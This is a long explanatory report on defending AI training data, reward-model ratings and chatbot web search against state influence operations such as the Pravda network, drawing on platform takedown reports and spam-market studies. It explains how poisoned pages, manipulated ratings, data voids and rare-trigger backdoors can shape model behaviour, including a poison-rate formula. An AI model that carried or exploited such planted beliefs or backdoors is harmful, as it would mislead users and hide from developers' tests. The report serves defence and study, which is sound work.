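# Defending AI training data and feedback channels against state adversaries

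## How outside text and ratings reach an AI model

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn first from a vast amount of text, most of it copied from the public web, and then from people's judgements of their answers. Many also look up web pages while answering. People outside the company that builds a model produce most of this material, and some of them may work for a government. Email providers, search engines and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia have fought organised manipulation for decades, and their experience is relevant to how AI developers might defend themselves.

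### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is a network of websites called Pravda. VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) described 193 "information portals" that shared infrastructure and published no original content, the oldest dating from 2013. They copied posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from local institutions. Five newer portals with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses aimed this material, much of it machine-translated, at Western countries, and published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023. The portals have no link to the Russian media outlets of the same name, according to *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's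 Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

By early 2025 there were 97 Pravda sites, including ones devoted to NATO and to Emmanuel Macron. The usual figure for their output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from a projection in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group counted articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in January and February 2025, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled that up to the whole network and a full year. Later accounts, including Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, reported this yearly rate as a count for 2024. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true rate was probably higher.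 Many of the articles were copies or translations of one another, though, so the number of distinct texts must be a good deal smaller.

The American Sunlight Project coined the term LLM grooming for mass publishing meant to shape what language models say. It inferred that the sites were aimed at machines because they were hard for people to use, with no search function, unreliable scrolling and overlapping pictures. The US site drew 955 visits in December 2024, far fewer than the number of articles it published in two days the next month. The median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The researchers reasoned that anyone who wanted human readers would have put resources into attracting them, as the Russian state broadcaster RT does. They suggested that the sites may also be meant to saturate the web so that other sites and Wikipedia pick up the material, and to make claims more believable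 through repeated exposure.

The inference is reasonable but uncertain. A year earlier, VIGINUM had interpreted the network as an effort to reach people through search engines, and the five portals did average about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. In 2025, DFRLab described the motives as reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions. The automated copying began years before ChatGPT existed. A web contractor paid by the page might well produce the same shoddy sites, regardless of the intended audience.

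A contractor seems to have built the sites. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) traced them to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea that may have been working for a client VIGINUM could not identify. Ukraine's counter-disinformation centre and the firm Molfar Intelligence later said they had confirmed the connection, according to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026). The European Union has sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder for spreading pro-Russian content, according to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, and a French entry in OpenSanctions' *Statements* links the company to policies attributable to the Russian government.

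The direct statements of intent to influence AI models come from people with no proven role in Pravda. Axios reported that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions, are more specific. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a project for Germany that claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The only visible connection between the SDA and Pravda is weak. VIGINUM saw 304 automated accounts from Doppelgänger, an SDA campaign, share six Pravda links. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape model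 responses, but "probably" would fit the public evidence better.

### From web page to model weights

Text can reach a model whether or not its publisher intended it to. A crawler, a program that follows links and site directories, saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, releases a new crawl about once a month, each with roughly 2 billion items. Developers extract the text, remove near-duplicates, and discard what scores low for quality. The remainder, usually combined with books, code and other sources, is the pretraining corpus. During training, the model predicts each next word in the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual word slightly more probable. A planted page in the corpus therefore changes the weights slightly, as does every other page.

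Most planted pages never reach the training corpus. Suppose an attacker publishes *N* pages, the crawler saves a fraction *c* of them, and the filters keep a fraction *f* of those. The inclusion probability, the chance that any one page ends up in the corpus, is *c* × *f*. The poison count, the number of planted documents the model trains on, is *N* × *c* × *f*. The poison rate is that count divided by the number of documents in the corpus. To take invented numbers, a million planted pages with *c* at 1% and *f* at 10% leave 1,000 documents, or one in a million in a corpus of a billion. An attacker can easily raise *N*, but republishing the same article on dozens of sites lowers *f* wherever developers remove duplicates. Planted text can also be lost during crawling. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, as DFRLab points out, so a page that loads its text by script is archived without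 that text.

Anyone who can put up a website or edit a page that others host can add text to this channel. VIGINUM found that a user had added two Pravda pages as sources to a French Wikipedia article on the Red Sea one day after the article was created. Human checking is likely to be weakest in smaller languages. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that safety teams may lack enough specialists in those languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

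The effect is slow to arrive. A page has to wait for a crawl, then for a developer to assemble a corpus, then for training and release, which together can take a year or more. Llama 3.1, the Meta model on which DFRLab ran its tests, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda text existed. (Audits have since found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a small share of the archive.)

The effect is also hard to reverse, and leaving a bad source out of the next model is much easier than removing its influence from the current one. Developers can give a finished model further training to suppress a behaviour, but only if they already know about it, and Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, judges such after-the-fact remedies immature and costly. Because this option exists, DFRLab's claim that the only fix for contaminated weights is to retrain the whole model is a little too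 strong.

### From ratings to a reward model

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through preference data. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In the standard method the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

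P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The assistant then writes large numbers of new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person reads most of those answers. If raters' choices have trained the reward model to give higher scores to a certain slant, it will also do so on questions that no rater saw.

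Fewer people can submit ratings than can publish text on the web. Companies hire and instruct their raters, often through contractors, so an outsider has to get hired, bribe someone or take over an account. But where a company also trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its product, anyone with an account can submit ratings. Each rating has more influence than a web page, because a preference dataset holds thousands or millions of comparisons while a text corpus holds billions of documents.

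A bad batch of ratings affects the model at the next round of post-training, typically weeks or months later. Undoing the damage is easier than with a poisoned corpus. The company has the ratings and usually knows which account submitted each one, so it can drop the suspect ratings, retrain the reward model and repeat post-training from a saved copy of the pretrained model. Bad ratings are harder to detect than to undo, because a dishonest preference looks just like an honest one.

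### From search query to answer

The third channel is web search, which does not change the model's weights. When a user asks about something recent or obscure, the chatbot turns the question into a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model may then repeat claims from those pages, with or without a link.

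Anyone with a website can take part here too, but the page has to rank in search results. VIGINUM did not find the French Pravda site among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but the site came top of Google for the odd string "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. Topics with few reliable pages are called data voids. According to the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), chatbots fetch whichever sites cover a topic when mainstream coverage is missing, and some publishers build sites to be fetched in this way. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims vary widely across audits.

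A new page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it, sometimes within hours. The chatbot's operator can block the domain just as quickly, which keeps the page out of the next answer. But the publisher can move to a new domain, and Pravda's managers had reorganised their web addresses several times by early 2025.

### What attackers want and what states can spend

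Someone with access to these channels might want to make the model favour a claim, a side or a product in its ordinary answers. This belief poisoning needs no secret signal and could affect anyone who asks about the topic, but the planted material has to compete with all the other training data on the subject.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early demonstration in which researchers added stickers to stop signs in training images so that an image classifier would make specific mistakes. Without the trigger, a backdoored model should behave normally, so routine testing can miss the fault. If the trigger is rare, little other training text will contain it and counteract the planted examples, which suggests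 that planting a backdoor might take far fewer documents than changing what a model believes.

An attacker might also want to make all of the model's answers worse. A government could find it useful for a rival's model to be unreliable. This is the least subtle of these aims, and the one a developer's ordinary quality tests are most likely to catch.

Profit-seeking spammers mostly want belief poisoning that makes a chatbot recommend their client's product. They and governments sometimes use the same suppliers. In 2026 an Israeli government agency paid for the Hanover Institute, a website that published more than 100 AI-written articles in under a month, apparently for chatbots to find. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reported that the American marketing firm behind the site also sells brands a service for shaping chatbot answers. One invoice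 for the project was for $900,000. Unlike Pravda, the site discloses its backer, as US law on foreign agents requires.

The clearest difference between a state and a spammer is that a state doesn't need to make a profit. A US site with 955 visits a month could not support itself through advertising, so a spammer would have closed it. States can also wait. Some of the portals had been running for a decade before VIGINUM exposed them. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) documented that the network grew within weeks of the exposure. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) describes Russia's propaganda system as deliberately built from replaceable parts.

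Money also buys staff and management. The EU sanctioned 24 SDA employees in November 2026 and alleged that the firm's major foreign operations need approval from the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). States also own news agencies and broadcasters, which publish openly in clean prose that a spam filter is unlikely to reject. Finally, a state can recruit or place insiders. Hershkovitz lists insiders and paid data labellers among the ways to reach a model. An employee with access to the training code could alter the training procedure itself, which a web page cannot do. None of the operations described above is known to have had someone with that access.

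### A defence that scales

A defence against an opponent with these means has to scale, which means that the resources it needs grow more slowly than the attack and that it still works after attackers adapt to it.

If an email spammer sends ten times as many messages, a team that reads and blocks them by hand needs ten times the staff. A list of banned sender addresses is not much better, because a new address costs almost nothing. A filter that learns from the messages users mark as spam meets the first condition, because a few hundred reports about one campaign let it stop millions of similar messages at very little cost per message. Spammers then misspell the telltale words or hide them in pictures. A filter that looks only at words will then fail, but one that retrains on fresh reports within hours and also weighs things a sender cannot easily replace, such as a domain's record of past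 mail, can meet the second condition as well.

How well a spam filter works still depends on the attacker. A filter that lets through one message in a thousand multiplies the sender's cost per delivered message by a thousand, and a spammer whose sales no longer cover that cost will stop, but a government may keep paying. A government can also have someone write one careful message to one official. A filter that is good at catching bulk mail is of little help there, because the message resembles nothing that users have reported.

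## What platform takedown reports show about state influence operations

Social media companies have the longest public record of defending against governments that keep funding an operation after a spammer would have given up. Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, began reporting in 2017 on influence operations, which are organised, often covert efforts to shape what the public of another country believes or does. Google, Twitter (now X) and, since 2024, OpenAI have also published reports.

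### How a takedown works

A takedown is a platform's removal of a whole network of accounts or pages at once. The investigation usually starts with a small clue. Public reports about a campaign against a human-rights group in late 2022 led Meta's investigators to a Chinese network of thousands of Facebook accounts, according to the *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI tipped Meta off about a network in Ghana, according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Of the seven new takedowns described in these two reports, two began with outside information, and public reporting helped with two more that Meta had started on its own.

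Investigators then look for other accounts that have something in common with the first ones. The operators of the Chinese accounts worked hundreds of miles apart but connected through the same proxy servers. They posted in office shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper in Beijing time. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, occasionally with what looked like a serial number from a list. Outside researchers used misspelled headlines, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", to find the same articles on other websites.

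Platforms are usually cautious about attribution. Meta linked the Chinese network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" and the Ghanaian network to a marketing firm, without naming a client. Meta removes a network's accounts together, and may also block its web addresses, ban the firm behind it, and publish technical details that help other companies search for the same operators.

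After removing an operation, Meta watches for its return. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) reports that when Meta launched Threads, a newer app, it found and blocked accounts linked to an old operation within 24 hours. Meta found a small Chinese network in late 2024 because it was looking for the return of one it had removed the year before.

Meta removes these networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them, regardless of what they post. Much propaganda is true, or is opinion that real citizens share, so a rule about content would require Meta to judge political claims in dozens of languages and would silence genuine users. People working in one office can also rewrite their posts more easily than they can hide that they work together. Meta can apply the rule to anyone.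 Meta (2022) removed a network linked to people associated with the US military, and in 2023 it removed one run by Turkish agencies that had spent about $667,000 on advertisements to a domestic audience.

The rule does not cover state broadcasters that publish under their own names, because they are not hiding who they are. Meta labels these outlets instead of removing them. The method also depends on records of logins, connections and payments that only the platform holds. A web crawler saves a page's text and address but little else that would reveal who wrote it.

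### Four operations

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It began targeting Americans in 2014, but Facebook did not announce that it had found the accounts until September 2017, ten months after the presidential election. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference gives figures from Facebook and Twitter. Facebook identified 470 accounts, which made 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017 and may have reached up to 126 million people. Twitter identified 3,814 accounts and notified about 1.4 million people who might have come into contact with them.

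Reach on that scale does not necessarily mean influence. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined a survey of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with records of what they could have seen. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

The IRA came back after earlier removals, and Facebook took down another 273 of its accounts and Pages in April 2018, most of them aimed at Russian speakers. In 2020, people linked to the IRA set up a fake news outlet that hired real freelance journalists. A tip from the FBI helped Facebook catch the operation early, when it had 13 accounts and two Pages.

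Secondary Infektion, also Russian, took longer to find. Facebook removed 16 accounts in May 2019, and DFRLab followed them to more than 30 other platforms (Euromaidan Press, *Secondary Infektion*, 2020). The research company Graphika eventually traced at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on over 300 platforms, going back to 2014 (Nimmo, François and colleagues, *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, 2020). The operators typically used an account for a single article and then abandoned it, sometimes within minutes. This left investigators few connections to follow, but it also left the accounts with no followers, and most of the articles went unnoticed. An important exception was a set of leaked documents on US–UK trade talks, which Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn held up at a press conference during Britain's 2019 election campaign. Reddit later said that accounts linked to Secondary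 Infektion had apparently posted them on its site.

The Chinese network that Meta traced from the human-rights group belonged to Spamouflage, the largest operation of the four. Platforms had been removing parts of it since 2019, but Meta did not establish that the clusters were one operation until 2023. That August it reported removing 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages. The operators had probably bought many of these Pages from spammers, along with fake followers who were mostly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil rather than the countries the operation targeted. The operators moved to smaller platforms as the large ones got better at blocking them. Meta found them on more than 50 sites, apparently including a Nigerian forum and the comments section of the Financial Times' Chinese-language publication.

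Google calls the same operation DRAGONBRIDGE and counts removals in "instances". *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* gives its count for that year, and Google reported more than 65,000 for 2023. Google put the total through March 2024 at over 175,000. Of the more than 57,000 YouTube channels it disabled in 2023, 80% had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos it suspended that year, 30% had no views and more than 65% had fewer than 100. In 2022, according to the South China Morning Post, about 42% of the videos had no views and 83% had fewer than 100. After years of removals, the operation was still producing videos in bulk, and they were drawing slightly more views, possibly from bots.

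Doppelgänger, the campaign of the Moscow contractor SDA, was much quicker to find. It began posting links to fake copies of European news sites in June 2022, and Meta took it down that September, removing 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages, one Group and 29 Instagram accounts, according to Meta (2022). About 4,000 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators spent about $105,000 on advertisements, according to a contemporary news story, *Meta reports takedowns of influence ops targeting US midterms, Ukraine war*.

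Doppelgänger was hard to remove. When Meta blocked its fake sites, the operators set up new addresses that redirected readers to them. When Meta blocked those too, the operators switched to addresses they had probably hijacked from unrelated websites. By August 2023, Meta had blocked more than 2,000 domains and tens of thousands of attempts to run fake accounts and Pages. By February 2025, according to Meta's tenth update on the operation, Doppelgänger had stopped posting links to its sites on Facebook and Instagram and was posting only images with a few words on them. Meta said it blocked most attempts before anyone saw them.

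Outside evidence is less favorable to Meta. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used leaked screenshots of SDA's advertising accounts and earlier detections of over 8,000 advertisements. It estimated that, after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023, the firm's advertisements drew more than 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. Both accounts may be right, because Meta's claim about blocking concerns late 2024. However, Meta was already calling the operation low-impact in August 2023.

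The operation met less resistance on X. Researchers cited by Euronews (2024) counted 4.6 million views of its posts there, about 2,025 per post. They flagged the posts to X on 15 July 2024 through a legally required reporting system. Six weeks later, 623 were still online and X had removed one of the accounts. The next spring, Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* (2025) found 279 posts on X aimed at Poland's election, a few months after the operators had stopped targeting Poland on Meta's apps.

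DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a system that had run continuously since 2022. Leaked SDA files from 2025 and 2026 show that the firm also uses other methods. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) found an internal report on the severed pig heads left outside nine mosques and cultural centres around Paris in September 2025. They also found a screenshot of a supposed think tank's website, registered in March 2026, that carried unsigned analyses.

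Takedowns therefore made Doppelgänger much less useful on the platform that pursued it hardest, but much of the activity continued elsewhere. For AI training data, the surviving websites matter more than the lost accounts. Meta can stop people from sharing a link, but it cannot take down the page, and in 2023 many of the fake news sites it had exposed were still adding articles. Crawlers can find these sites without a Facebook post, and auditors have found Doppelgänger pages in Common Crawl. Search companies can do more about websites. Google has blocked over 1,000 fake news sites run by four Chinese PR firms from its results since 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*.

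### Separating volume from effect

The number of accounts removed says little about an operation's influence. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations at Graphika, Meta and OpenAI, proposed a way to compare them by how far they spread. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which he published in 2020, uses only evidence that outsiders can observe and check. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
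|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat its claims |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

By these definitions, most of Spamouflage's activity belongs in Category 2, because it appeared on dozens of platforms and mainly reached its own fake accounts. The IRA had far fewer Facebook accounts than Spamouflage but belongs in a much higher category, because American newspapers quoted its invented citizens and members of Donald Trump's campaign shared their posts. Secondary Infektion was obscure until a party leader presented one set of documents it had spread, which were apparently genuine, at a press conference.

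Operators prefer to measure their work by volume. In files leaked in 2024, SDA claimed to have posted 33.9 million comments in four months, according to VSquare. Nimmo and his colleagues at Meta had already pointed out that such contractors have a reason to exaggerate, and to keep using methods that don't work, as long as the client pays. A contractor's persistence is therefore poor evidence that its methods work. SDA's claims about training AI models warrant the same caution.

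The scale is poorly suited to operations that do not seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, makes this criticism in general terms, and it applies especially to data poisoning. A website that nobody reads would rank at the bottom of the scale even if its text ended up in the training data of every major model, so the Pravda network's tiny audiences are not evidence that it failed to influence chatbots. The low rankings do show that governments have paid for large amounts of clumsy material over many years, and an AI developer should expect them to do so again.

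### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI sees a different side of these operations, in which operators draft articles, translate comments and write reports to their managers. In its first report on influence operations, in 2024, OpenAI placed none of them above Category 2, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 it banned accounts, probably Chinese, that were stirring up opposition to American data centres. It put that campaign in Category 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*.

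OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4, and they were the first it considered high-impact.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under the name of an invented director. They recruited local staff, who wrote most of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators also produced fake leaked documents and audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The rating of 5 seems to be based on another episode, described in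 NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one such event took place, and a Polish news site reported it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

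The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the US–Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that roughly a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and later took down their author pages. The operators' social media comments attracted few views or replies. OpenAI likewise found that, across the campaigns it examined, stories placed in established outlets spread further than posts from fake accounts.

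Those placed stories would also be the hardest for a training-data filter to catch. They are original, fluent and hosted by real publications, so removing duplicates and blocking known propaganda sites would not remove them. But there were about 100 of them in 15 months, while the American Sunlight Project estimated that the Pravda network was publishing more than that every 15 minutes. Training experiments are needed to test whether 100 such articles can influence a model more than millions of low-quality ones.

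OpenAI also sees only part of these operations. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) pointed out that operators often use several companies' models. The Russians in Latin America used AI for a minority of their fake material, and their internal reports took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check each claim against public sources. OpenAI's findings cover people who used its chatbot and don't show whether their articles entered anyone's training data.

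### What case reports cannot show

Takedown reports describe only the operations that were found, and nobody knows how many remain. Spamouflage was exposed by its reuse of headlines and comments, while Secondary Infektion, which avoided reusing accounts, lasted about five years. If careful operators survive longer, published cases will make state operations look clumsier than they are. The average time to detection is also misleading, because it leaves out operations that are still undetected.

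Companies also choose what to publish. Meta says its threat reports are meant to reflect only "notable trends and investigations", not all of its enforcement. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of attempts it catches, or check that it reports embarrassing cases as readily as successes. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that public understanding of influence operations rests largely on data from the companies themselves. CheckFirst could estimate advertising clicks only because someone leaked SDA's files.

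The reports also lack a comparison group, so they can't establish that a takedown caused a change in an operation's behavior. Meta believes that Doppelgänger stopped posting links because Meta blocked them so consistently. That is plausible, since the operators kept their websites running and continued at higher volumes on other platforms, but SDA's clients might have changed their priorities anyway. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a study by Meta's researchers of six removals of hate groups from Facebook. The people closest to each group reacted with a short backlash, then engaged less with the network and with hateful content, according to Rosen. State operations may respond differently because their operators are paid to continue.

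### The people who do this work

Many of the teams behind this record have shrunk or closed since 2022. A Carnegie Endowment guide to investigating influence operations (2022) still had a chapter by three members of Twitter's integrity team. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and laid off about half the staff within days. Since 2018 the company had released archives of posts from the state-linked networks it removed, so that outsiders could study them and question its conclusions. Those releases stopped after the sale, and in 2023 the company ended free access to its data for researchers. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its replacement is open to fewer people.

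The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed many of Twitter's archives, faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas from critics who accused it of helping the government censor Americans. By mid-2024 it had lost its founding director and much of its staff. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre.

The US government withdrew for similar reasons. In July 2023 a federal judge restricted officials' contacts with social media companies, and that November Meta said the government had stopped sharing information on foreign election interference. The Supreme Court threw out the restrictions in June 2024, but the government soon shut down its units working on foreign influence. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire that December, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded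 the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had been the bureau's main channel for passing platforms tips like the one that exposed the IRA's fake news outlet in 2020.

Europeans and journalists now do more of the public investigation of influence operations. VIGINUM exposed Pravda, reporters at Delfi Estonia obtained both sets of SDA files, and a Swedish study, Pamment and Tsurtsumia's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, used leaked files to examine the firm's capabilities. These investigators can read websites and leaked memos, but they cannot see account login records.

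AI companies have such records for their own users, and they can automate part of the search. At an OpenAI event, Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang described using AI agents to find suspicious patterns and carry out larger investigations. If that works, the work an investigation takes might grow more slowly than the number of fake accounts. The agents would still need a first lead, and in the published cases that lead has often come from someone outside the company.

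## What measurements of spam and fake-account markets show

Companies that remove spam and fake accounts can count what they caught, but not what they missed. Researchers have got around this by infiltrating a spam network, ordering the goods that spammers advertise and buying fake accounts by the thousand. Most of the people they studied wanted to make money, so the results are most useful for showing which defences hurt a business.

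### Twelve million emails per sale

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that follow a criminal's orders). Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines, eight of which the researchers ran. The researchers used these machines to swap the links in the spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The copy showed an error message at checkout, so nobody paid.

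Over 26 days, the hijacked computers received orders to send about 348 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. Excluding automated visitors, the researchers counted 10,522 visits. Twenty-eight people tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails, and their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

The researchers also added their own test addresses to the mailing lists. Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, and Hotmail put none there. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filter, so a spammer could still reach people there no matter how good Gmail's filter became.

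At the going rate of just under $80 per million emails, hiring someone to send this spam would have cost about ten times what the 28 sales were worth. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided the fee. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, and estimated that the whole botnet could bring in $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, before the pharmacy took its share. They warned others not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere, since it rests on 28 sales from one botnet. The thin margin is the more useful finding, because it means a modest rise in costs might have put the campaign out of business.

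### Cutting off payment

A spammer who sells pills needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a bank that accepts card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (*Click Trajectories*, 2011) studied which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010, traced the companies behind the linked sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

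The researchers could see which bank received the money for 76 of the orders. The payments went to only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. One Russian registrar accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily switch to another, and domains often cost less than a dollar in bulk. Hosting was also easy to replace because thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers could supply it.

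A new bank was harder to find because few banks knowingly accepted this kind of business, and opening an account took days or weeks of checks by the bank, the card network and a payment processor. The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but almost always to one the researchers had already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could update the list of banks with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. *Priceless*, a 2012 follow-up by Damon McCoy and colleagues, examined what happened when brand owners used test purchases to get sellers' accounts closed. Sellers struggled to replace the accounts, and some businesses shut down. Others began screening their customers to keep investigators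 out.

This method depends on shoppers who pay by card, but people who buy fake accounts and fake "likes" will pay in other ways. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest in a series of tests in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga buys fake engagement and checks what platforms do about it. The sellers relied mainly on cryptocurrency, and investigators could reliably trace only four of ten payments from end to end. One seller, based in Russia, received an estimated $265,000 in two years. Visa has no merchant account to close when a seller is paid in cryptocurrency, but the exchanges that hold the sellers' money could still act.

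### Filtering at registration

Platforms can also try to stop fake accounts at sign-up. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013) worked with Twitter to find out why this was failing. Over ten months they bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, at a median price of four cents each. At that price, all of them would have cost around $5,000.

Twitter's defences at the time mostly targeted bad behaviour, such as posting spam links, so there was little to detect in an account that did nothing. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left idle. Merchants took advantage of this by registering accounts in advance, typically a month before selling them. Some advertised an account's age.

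The merchants' software left traces, however. It generated names from a formula, skipped steps that real people take when they join, and filled in the sign-up form at a characteristic speed. Thomas and colleagues turned these traces into rules for each merchant and applied them to a year of Twitter registrations. Twitter suspended the several million accounts that matched, and very few owners appealed. From the appeals, the researchers estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 suspended accounts belonged to a genuine user.

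A few thousand dollars' worth of purchases had therefore exposed millions of accounts, the kind of leverage a defence needs to scale. The effect faded quickly, though. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately after the purge, but only 54% of the 6,879 they bought two weeks later. The merchants had made new accounts and had not noticeably raised their prices. Thomas and colleagues had expected their rules to become outdated, because merchants can change their software. To keep up, a platform would have to continue buying accounts and rewriting its rules.

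Simple obstacles also helped. When too many registrations came from one internet address, Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. The merchants failed 92% of the time, but they could keep trying. Such checks still vary widely between platforms. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues created accounts automatically in 2025, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once, but the same approach worked on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X.

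### Raising the price of an account

Many platforms now text a code to each new user's phone. Sellers get around this with "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and receive the codes for customers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has tracked their prices since 2024 and covers more than 500 platforms and nearly every country.

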